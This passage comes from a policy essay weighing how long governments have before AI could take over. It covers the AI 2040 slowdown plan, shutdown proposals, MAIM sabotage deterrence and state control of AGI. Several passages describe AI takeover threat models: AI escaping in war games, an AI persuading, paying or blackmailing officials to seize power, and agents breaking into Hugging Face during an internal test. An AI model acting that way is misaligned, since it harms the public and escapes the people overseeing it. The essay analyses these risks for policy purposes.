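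Alexander gives several reasons for not pausing much longer than ten years. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A secret project would eventually make progress, and better chips and algorithms would make small hidden clusters more dangerous. Kokotajlo would extend the pause if alignment went badly and shorten it if the deal were about to collapse.

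If the deal collapsed, governments would have much less time than before it, because world compute would have grown. In the story, it reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, around 200 times what governments counted at the start. Kokotajlo's example is a world that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and a month away in 2033. To prevent a collapse, each side gets the means to destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize or wreck the machines with less risk of a world war.

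### How likely the authors think it is

*AI 2040* also sketches the alternatives, under letters close to Greenblatt's but with some changes. Plan B now includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects, Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, and Plan S is a complete shutdown. In a supplement, Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how each would go if a government or company tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto collected the results:

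| Plan | Time from AI that replaces programmers to takeover-capable AI | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China, spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
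| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland calls the precise figures rough guesses and is confident only that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. By his estimates, Plan C gains about a month over Plan D but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points, so most of the improvement must come from how seriously the company takes safety rather than from the extra time. Plan A involves a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D.

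The chance of adoption is usually quoted as 5–20%, which 80,000 Hours gives for Plan A "or something like it". The supplement's 3–15% may be lower simply because it refers to a narrower plan. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combined with the 5–20% range, this gives a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. In the supplement, individual authors give higher estimates of the risk, putting the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan A at 19% to 30%.

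Plan A may be worth working on even though it is unlikely. In 2025 Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go to Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. By Lifland's figures, moving the world from Plan D to Plan A adds 47 percentage points to the chance of avoiding takeover, and moving it from D to C adds 15. Working on Plan C is therefore better only if the move to C is more than about three times as easy to bring about as the move to A. That could well be true for somebody inside an AI company, but it probably isn't for a senator.

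The authors have since changed their minds about the order, and in August 2026 they suggested that the United States might begin with rules for its own companies and turn to China afterwards. Their options included a temporary pause on improving frontier models, and a rule that companies could automate research only with models at least nine months old. Kokotajlo's preferred version limits the share of compute that companies may use for research. In July he suggested 20%, compared with perhaps half today, and guessed that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. A takeoff that would have taken a year would then take between sixteen months and two years. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that the share should be more like 10%.

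The change makes sense because the plan as written could start too late. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and the deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029. A domestic rule could begin much sooner because it doesn't need other countries to agree. It would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models.

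### Would leaders accept the premise by 2028?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the plan needs leaders to be convinced by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy and China policy are the same problem. Most politicians treat the two as separate. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that policymakers would be persuaded by something so far outside their experience.

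*AI 2040* first answers that it is a recommendation and not a forecast. That is fair but doesn't go very far, because a recommendation still needs somebody who might follow it. Kokotajlo's better answer is that governments can change course very quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to issuing the export control order against Anthropic. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. Leaders could also want a deal without fearing misaligned AI. A president might worry that a chief executive with an army of AIs could take power, or that a frightened rival would start a war.

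Kokotajlo's own war games are less encouraging. In about 100 exercises, most of which began a few months before the automation of AI research, players quite often had the United States and China agree to unplug their data centres, but usually after an AI had escaped, when it was too late. About ten other games began with both governments already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Most players know the subject well, so the games are weak evidence about real presidents. But they support the pessimists on the most important point here, that when leaders agree to act, they tend to do so late. Beginning with domestic rules removes only one of the reader's two obstacles, since Congress could regulate American companies without any theory about China.

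### Would governments simply take the companies over?

The same reader thought the authors had missed the most likely response, which is for the government to seize the AI companies. If voters dislike the companies and both candidates are competing to sound tough, seizure is the simplest thing to promise, and the government has legal powers that might allow it. The reader also doubted that private ownership could survive a deal with China, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would be unlikely to leave it in private hands.

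Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has argued separately that states will take control of AGI because they are responsible for security. This would require much less of officials than Plan A does. They would only have to see AGI as a source of military power, which defence ministries are quick to notice, even if they didn't believe that an AI might take over. If Herd is right, governments are unlikely to let the window pass without acting, but a state that takes control of AGI for security reasons might speed up development instead of slowing or stopping it.

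The authors told a similar critic, the AI policy commentator Séb Krier, that Plan A does not nationalise anyone and is meant to spread power. They added that the government already has strong powers over AI companies, and that openness would let the public see how it used them. This explains their aims but does not show that a frightened government would go no further than Plan A. The charge that they ignored a government takeover of the companies is not quite right, because in their Plan B the government merges the big laboratories into one project under the president. They consider Plan B much worse than Plan A, partly because of the risk of war.

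So far the American government has asserted control without taking ownership, as in its export control order against Anthropic. That gives some support to Herd's broader claim about control, and less to the reader's prediction of seizure. Even seizure would leave a deal possible, since a single state-run project is easier to pause than several private ones. Seizure would conflict more with the principle that companies in many countries should share the frontier.

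### Would a full shutdown be better?

Plan A concedes too much for people who think that any further progress is too dangerous. Its authors have some sympathy with this view and say that Plan S might be better. In their version of Plan S, governments ban research into better models but let existing ones keep running. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. Hamamoto reports that they also think inexpert regulators would find Plan S harder to get wrong.

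They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. Less alignment research would have been done by then, because researchers would have had only old models to study. A slow advance also keeps the open projects ahead of any secret one. Supporters of a shutdown can reply that a treaty could last longer than Plan A's supporters expect. Kokotajlo accepts that this is the main point of disagreement, and says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if stable deals lasting decades looked feasible.

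Another objection is that publishing all research would speed up dangerous discoveries. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong post feared that somebody might find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. They wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. One reply was that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it in secret. An author added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the idea if there was the will for it.

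Another participant suggested restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. One author called this one of about five plans that could compete with their own. Its great advantage is that if the restrictions broke down, the damage would be smaller, because companies would have to build data centres before they could race. Its weakness is that companies would keep any better algorithms they had found in the meantime.

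### What inspectors could miss

Some critics think that even the chip count goes too far and would amount to global surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes this. The thresholds in *AI 2040* largely support its reply, since 2,800 H100-equivalents is far more than any home or small business has. The 16-chip limit in the MIRI treaty is much closer to what one might have.

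The opposite worry is that the checks would catch too little. Kokotajlo replies that the danger from hidden chips depends on how fast takeoff is. If a secret project with 1% of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects with the other 99% could do so in a few months if there were no deal. Anyone who thinks small hidden projects are very dangerous should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race. This is a good argument for preferring the deal to no deal, but it doesn't make the deal safe, because in a fast enough takeoff a hidden project could win while the open ones obeyed the rules.

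The devices might also take longer to develop than planned. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts that a delay would make the plan riskier, slower, more frantic and more expensive, but still considers the plan the best available. The fallback is to switch everything off, which makes that claim easier to believe for a delay of a few months than for one of several years, when the pressure to turn the chips back on would be immense.

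Punishing a country that cheats could be harder than catching it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied intelligence explosions, pointed out that a country which destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to ignore the cheating. Kokotajlo says this mutual loss is deliberate, because nobody should destroy data centres over a trade dispute. He concedes that governments might be unwilling to act if a rival claimed to have found a safe route to superintelligence and the claim seemed likely to be true.

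Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators see exactly what a company is doing and wrongly approve it. Even perfect inspection would not prevent this mistake, which he thinks is most likely early in the deal, before officials have had time to learn.

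## The view that no such deadline is close

Pessimists and planners both expect AI to become able to take over within a few years unless somebody stops it. Other researchers also expect AI to transform society, but doubt that so much will depend on one date. They think AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, which would leave governments time to respond as the changes happen.

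### Why the effects may come slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions about AI by how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. They call people who take only the potential seriously technological determinists. This group includes many chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep society safe. By that description, supporters of a treaty to halt AI are also technological determinists. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions against disruption. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think too few others do.

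Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. The researchers agree with the sceptic that trials are a bottleneck, but ask how to ease it, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or redesigning the regulator.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on making every model safe or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They think institutions need serious reform and that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, is the most neglected defence. No single order or treaty could provide either.

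Resilience is better suited to dangers a country can recover from, such as a cyberattack, than to a takeover, which is lasting by definition and so has to be prevented. But if computers and power grids were better defended, AI would need greater abilities to take over, and it would reach that point later. Someone who firmly believes in a deadline therefore also has reason to want resilience.

The position has changed since Narayanan and Kapoor first set it out in April 2025, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and expected its transformative effects to take decades. Developers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, then people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them, and each step has its own speed limit. In their slides, they give the example of language models,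 which led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps. They also point out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Its authors are now more cautious. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were planning regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of such a change. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended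 ones.

In 2025 they saw no reason to expect a deadline. They now see none unless AI automates its own research, which is what the pessimists expect. Narayanan is still not worried about that possibility, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be true, but an AI system could become able to seize power while most people still had jobs.

### Which stage a takeover would need

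Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three stages that forecasters often confuse:

- **Existence.** A system with a given capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment.** Companies have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
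- **Transformation.** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The gaps between the stages have sometimes been long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will be as slow, because software spreads almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

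The length of the window depends on which stage a takeover requires and which stage alarms officials. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with the abilities needed for a takeover first exists in 2029, such systems are widely used by 2034, and society cannot function without them by 2045. Officials might become alarmed in 2028, because of what earlier systems can do, or only in 2034, when they see AI in use everywhere.

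| What a takeover requires | Date | Window if officials are convinced in 2028 | Window if officials are convinced in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists | 2029 | 1 year | None (5 years too late) |
| Wide use | 2034 | 6 years | None |
| Society depends on it | 2045 | 17 years | 11 years |

The monitoring system that takes 21 months to decide on and build would be ready too late for the one-year window but well within the longer ones. With 17 years, governments could try a measure, see it fail and try another.

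Slow deployment helps only if AI must be widely deployed before it can take over. Otherwise it can make things worse, because officials who look to the economy for signs of danger will see nothing unusual. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security policy respond to AI capabilities, which can be dangerous before wide deployment, while policy on jobs and education can wait for economic effects.

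### Odds instead of a date

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the deadline is close for a different reason, which concerns the first stage, whether such systems will exist soon at all. Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November, and they disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity. Patel hosted the debate and summarised it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In this version of the intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, and the supply of data not generated by AI stays roughly fixed. Efficiency gains alone carry the explosion through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, perhaps with ten years of progress in six months.

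Patel summarised Erdil as giving around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, but the summary does not define the term. This is not the same as a median date for AI that could take over. An AI could outperform every expert years before machines did all the work in the economy, or take over without machines ever reaching that point.

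Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of the explosion before 2029 is also little comfort to a government that needs time. If the government had started on the 21-month monitoring system in the month of the debate, it would have finished in August 2028. If it starts in June 2027, it will finish in March 2029, and by his estimate there is about a one-in-five chance that the explosion will have happened by then. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their odds were not hugely different and that civilisation needed a workable plan either way.

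The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that governments should plan for a wide range of dates rather than choose between such forecasters, because well-informed people disagree so much. His own forecast is for when AI could take over if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, a point close to the end of the window as defined here. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

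Forecasters known for predicting early dates have also given wide ranges. Kokotajlo once gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided that forecast by American presidential terms, which put 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved towards earlier dates, so the current term would now get a larger share.

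Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, because by then only the bluntest measures will be left.

A wide range of possible dates also makes slow projects worth starting. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to training inspectors or building a new agency, although a late safeguard might mean losing control for good rather than just wasted work. A government would therefore also want a quick measure in reserve, such as switching off data centres. Plans for the 2030s also shouldn't rely on today's conditions. Ord suggests that China could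 be ahead in chips by 2035, which would undermine any treaty that depends on controlling one Taiwanese manufacturer.

One reader of Ord's essay replied that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because early arrival is more dangerous and work designed for it usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work designed for late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. Another reader doubted that people would agree on when AI had become able to take over, since they have argued for years about whether AGI has already arrived. Ord accepted that the threshold was vague but knew of no precise one that would serve the same purpose. If the second reader is right, a government that waited for agreement that the deadline was near might never get it.

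### The case for letting government respond

Dean Ball, the critic of a superintelligence ban quoted earlier, doubts that governments should try to get ahead of AI in most areas. Ball, lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses. He holds this view even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

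Ball's main reason is that nobody yet knows what form the technology will take. Future AIs might learn on the job by holding enormous amounts of text in working memory, or by continually changing their own internal settings, and Ball thinks the two would need completely different rules. Early rules are also hard to undo. He expects legal thresholds based on training compute to become outdated, and would rather regulate companies based on how much they spend on research. He thinks a government needs much more confidence in a forecast to impose it on millions of people than a person needs to bet on it privately.

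Ball does think governments should act early against well-defined threats, such as future quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and in biosecurity and cybersecurity, where specific technical remedies exist. He also supports transparency rules and whistleblower protections, because they would help in almost any future. He has followed his own advice about responding to evidence, opposing California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supporting its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models impressed him.

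Responding to harm after it appears works well when the harm comes in visible stages and the early ones are survivable. Fraud, job losses and probably most cyberattacks fit that description. A takeover fits it only if something alarming but recoverable happens first, early enough to leave time for a response. Ball himself says that governments are best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, which markets and insurance handle poorly. Much therefore depends on the exceptions he makes for transparency rules and whistleblowers, because a reactive government cannot respond to a system it doesn't know about.

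### A takeover that starts inside a few companies

Slow adoption by the public offers little protection if the AIs running inside a few companies are enough for a takeover. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made this case in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published eleven days before the Erdil debate. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

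Sarma and colleagues cite a 2018 essay by Christiano for the view that AI's capabilities will improve continuously and observably, with weaker systems transforming the world first. But steady progress can still be very fast, and a takeover may not need wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, the last AI needs only a few senior officials to rely on its advice. An AI might not need anyone's permission, either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, before anyone had deployed them outside the company.

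According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny in their 2025 essay that a more capable AI system automatically becomes a more powerful one, and they look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety. A highly capable system that cannot spend money, give orders or reach the internet has little power, and people decide whether to give it more. Ball adds that connecting AI to the physical world takes decades of new equipment and infrastructure, which stories of an overnight takeover leave out. He also thinks that an AI seeking power would probably create enormous economic value, as successful corporations do, instead of staging a violent uprising.

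These answers work best against the idea that superintelligence would control the world the moment it existed. They are less convincing about a system that can persuade, pay or blackmail people who already have power. Coups succeed by getting soldiers and officials to follow new orders, without replacing any machinery. An AI that took over a government this way could use the existing workforce while it built whatever else it needed. An AI that got rich would not be safe either, since money is one of the easier things to turn into political influence.

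A better argument for Kapoor and colleagues' view is that AI is stronger at tasks with easily checked results than at open-ended ones. Seizing a country is about as open-ended as a task can be. AI has become so good at mathematics and programming by practising thousands of times with a reliable score at the end, and nobody can rehearse a takeover that way. But parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, are easy to check, and AI might be superb at those parts while still poor at long-term strategy.

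Regularly testing AI on open-ended research could show whether the gap is closing. But companies may be using better models internally than the ones outsiders can test. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure how much of their research is done by AI, in a form they could share if governments needed it. They suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plan based on distant dates.

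## The view that an alarmed government could make things worse

People who disagree about how much time governments will have still mostly agree that officials should understand AGI sooner rather than later. Some researchers are less sure, because an official who becomes convinced that AGI is near learns both that it is dangerous and that somebody may soon own it. That official might conclude that the safest course is for their government to own it first.

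### How recognition could start a race

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argued that AI research may reach a "runway", when scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and only engineering remains. Before that stage, more funding achieves little. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the work. By 1942 physicists had a list of separate problems that large teams could work on at the same time, and 0.4% of GDP was enough.

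While AGI looks distant, governments lose little by cooperating on AI. Levin and Maas expect this to change abruptly when a government concludes that it could sprint to AGI if it committed enough resources. It then reasons that its rival could do the same, so it starts at once, even if it is unsure that a sprint would succeed. This can happen even if neither side has hostile aims. On this account, governments' recognition of advanced AI shortens the time left before AI becomes able to take over.

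They thought a sprint would cost something like $80 billion a year, more than companies could pay. Five years later, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) found that a national project with the Apollo programme's share of GDP would spend about $244 billion a year, roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware. A government that joined the race now could therefore speed it up mainly by pooling the companies' chips rather than by adding money.

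Levin and Maas describe the race as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma instead. A country does best to race if its rival races, but it does better to hold back if its rival holds back, because a race could end in loss of control. Two countries in a trust dilemma can keep to a pause for purely selfish reasons, provided each believes the other will.

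Which dilemma the countries face depends on what their leaders believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, two evenly matched states each value winning safely at 1 and losing safely at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one secretly races and is certain to win, it gets 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. Cheating is then the better choice only if a catastrophe would be less than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. If the cheat has only a 70% chance of winning, because nobody is sure how to build superintelligence, that figure falls to 0.9.

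The full model gives the same pattern. Leaders are more likely to race if they are certain that superintelligence is possible, and more likely to pause if they think losing control would be worse. Recognition can change both beliefs, but if it changes only the first, it makes a race more likely. In the simplified version, leaders who were certain of winning and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would cheat unless they thought a catastrophe would be at least 49 times as bad as winning would be good. Human extinction might well be that bad, but leaders who had heard only that AGI was close would not be thinking about extinction.

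American politicians mostly see advanced AI as a race to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and that President Trump says whoever wins AI wins. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, recognising advanced AI might not make Washington much keener to race, but an American crash programme could persuade Beijing to start its own.

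### Deterrence by sabotage

A convinced government could also try to stop its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected any great power to act if another tried to build superintelligence. They proposed turning this into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side threatens to sabotage any project of the other's that looks like a bid for dominance. The threats escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and perhaps on targets unrelated to AI. Under MAIM, a state would attack before the dangerous system was finished, rather than in retaliation as in nuclear deterrence.

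The scheme could lengthen the time before AI can take over, because its main proposed red line is fully automated AI research, the step that would otherwise shorten that time most. Barnett and Scher point out that the threat of sabotage alone might make countries police themselves, if each could see and disrupt what the other was doing. Even if deterrence failed, sabotage could slow AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis describes war games in which the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly. If sabotage cut the pace by a quarter, two years of progress would take two years and eight months.

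The threat of attack could also backfire, because a government that expects one has a reason to finish before its rival is ready, or to hide the project from foreign inspectors and its own legislature. Abecassis doubts that the red line on automated research would work. The research might advance too fast for anyone to notice in time, or so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Rivals would need inspections to tell when someone had crossed the line, but the scheme relies on threats to get those inspections. Sabotage also tends to delay projects rather than end them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch.

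Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to these and other critics. They write that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be exact, noting that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They hope deterrence will hold for some years while the two sides build a verification system, which neither would otherwise hurry to do. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that either country could pull decisively ahead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one.

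They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their scheme. That is largely true, but governments start to feel the danger only when they take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief has one benefit, since politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research, but they can imagine an attack if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

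Marsh thinks sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war. A war over Taiwan might delay takeover-capable AI by cutting off the supply of chips, which shows that delay by itself has little value.

### Who would control a state project

An alarmed government might take over AGI development in its own country. According to *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, the benefits include having fewer takeover-capable systems in circulation, and the drawbacks include a dangerous concentration of power.

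Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note whose conclusions are weakly held, explains how the concentration could come about:

1. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. The board then controls the AGI and all the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
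3. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project could run almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. Unless somebody quickly stopped it, the project would in effect be a world government.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over. A national project has no such authority above it, although other countries might win a share by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories. The argument also assumes that the AI does what its owners want, and it is much weaker if progress is slow or competitors soon catch up.

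Forethought concludes that the possibility of world government makes a state-led project more desirable, because company boards weren't designed to hold political power and a chief executive could become a dictator. It also expects the government to step in eventually whatever anyone prefers, with a project "set up in haste" and no foreign partners, which is a reason to decide the terms early. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and a temporary constitution that members must renegotiate after some years. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the models or attack.

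China would be the most important of those outsiders, and it is hard to see what would reassure it. China could still see a coalition that protects its members from one another's ambitions as the bid for dominance that states are supposed to punish under MAIM.

Even a purely American project could have better safeguards than one officials improvised in a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AGI to companies would. Under its proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs, and both junior staff and leaders would be able to trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would prepare for diplomacy, and the leadership would keep the option of giving up the race if AGI proved too hard to make safe. The board would need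 an act of Congress, so a president who nationalised AI during a four-month window would probably have to proceed without the board.

### Policy made in a hurry

Governments can do harm even if they neither race nor seize anything. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the greatest danger between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence, a period that Leicht thinks will probably last years. Office workers will be losing their jobs, countries without access to the best AI will fear being left behind, and politicians will be ready to take drastic measures, some of them disastrous. Officials will face so many warnings that they will struggle to tell which ones matter. A shock that finally persuades them could come too late for the state to become able to act.

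Leicht therefore advises against designing detailed policies for superintelligence now, because nobody knows enough about it and earlier attempts mostly did not apply. Leicht instead recommends softening AI's effects on jobs, spreading access to AI and helping governments understand it, so that they are ready to decide when the time comes.

Astral Codex Ten gives the usual reply, taken from the economist Milton Friedman, that big political changes happen in crises and are shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. A government with no plan will adopt whatever proposal is available rather than wait for better information, and that proposal may well be the Manhattan Project. Leicht's advice is safer to follow for detailed rules about systems that do not exist yet than for a register of chips, which would be useful under almost any policy.

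Marsh shares some of Leicht's worry about proposals that look good at first. Securing data centres against foreign spies would protect dangerous models from theft but also make it easier to hide an intelligence explosion. Export controls on chips slow China down but encourage smuggling.

Marsh nevertheless wants many more people in the US government who understand AGI. He accepts that this could backfire by making bad regulation more likely or helping the executive branch take sole control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback because the United States is still fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. He asserts the point about coups more than he argues for it, and a president with a superintelligent army would severely test that resistance. But Marsh is probably right about expertise. The routes to disaster described above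 mostly involve officials who understand little about AGI except that it is powerful, and officials could learn that much even if experts were kept out of government.

### The same recognition date with two different outcomes

Suppose the White House recognises advanced AI in January 2028, and AI would become able to take over in January 2030 if governments did nothing. The second date is about a year after the median date Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours for full automation of AI research.

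In one branch, the president pools the companies' chips in a crash programme. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, about a year's normal growth. But better algorithms also drive progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together they give a twelvefold gain each year, so a single fourfold jump in compute would bring takeover-capable AI forward by about seven months, to June 2029. The time saved could be smaller, because engineers would need time to test such large training runs, or larger, because AI researchers would have more chips for experiments. Berg and Ho's full national project would bring compute forward by about two years, but doing so would take two and a half years, longer than this window.

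In the other branch, the president uses the same months to negotiate a verified slowdown with China. Lifland estimates that going from the automation of programming to takeover-capable AI would take about six years under a deal and about one year in a race, which suggests that a deal would delay takeover-capable AI by about five years.

| Response | Takeover-capable AI | Time after recognition | Monitoring system that takes 21 months |
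|---|---|---|---|
| No change of pace | January 2030 | 24 months | 3 months to spare |
| Crash programme | June 2029 | 17 months | 4 months late |
| Crash programme, then a one-year halt | June 2030 | 29 months | 8 months to spare |
| Negotiated slowdown | January 2035 | 84 months | 63 months to spare |

The window is 24 months in every row because it assumes no government action. The crash programme with a halt resembles Plan B, in which the United States builds a lead and uses it to work on safety. Under this programme, AI becomes able to take over five months later than if the government did nothing, but only if the project actually stops just short of a threshold that nobody can see, while China is still a year behind.

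If a crash programme and a negotiated slowdown were the only possible responses, alarming the government would add time on average whenever the chance of a slowdown was above about 10%. *AI 2040* puts the chance of its version of a slowdown at 3–15%, though the chance should be higher once a president is convinced. The average also counts every month equally, but the seven months lost to a crash programme might be the ones in which researchers could have learned most from nearly dangerous systems. A crash programme could also start a war.

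Planners can therefore improve both how early officials are convinced and what those officials do next. Convincing the White House a year earlier, in January 2027, would lengthen the window to 36 months. But if this led to the same crash programme, ready by the same date, AI would become able to take over after 29 months. A president convinced a year later, with a workable agreement already prepared, could have 84 months.

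## When senior officials recognise what is coming

The first disagreement about the window is over when it opens. Pessimists expect senior officials to understand AGI only after takeoff has begun, while *AI 2040* has a president act in 2029, before takeoff. Governments have now said and done enough about advanced AI to allow a rough check on which view is right.

### What could convince officials

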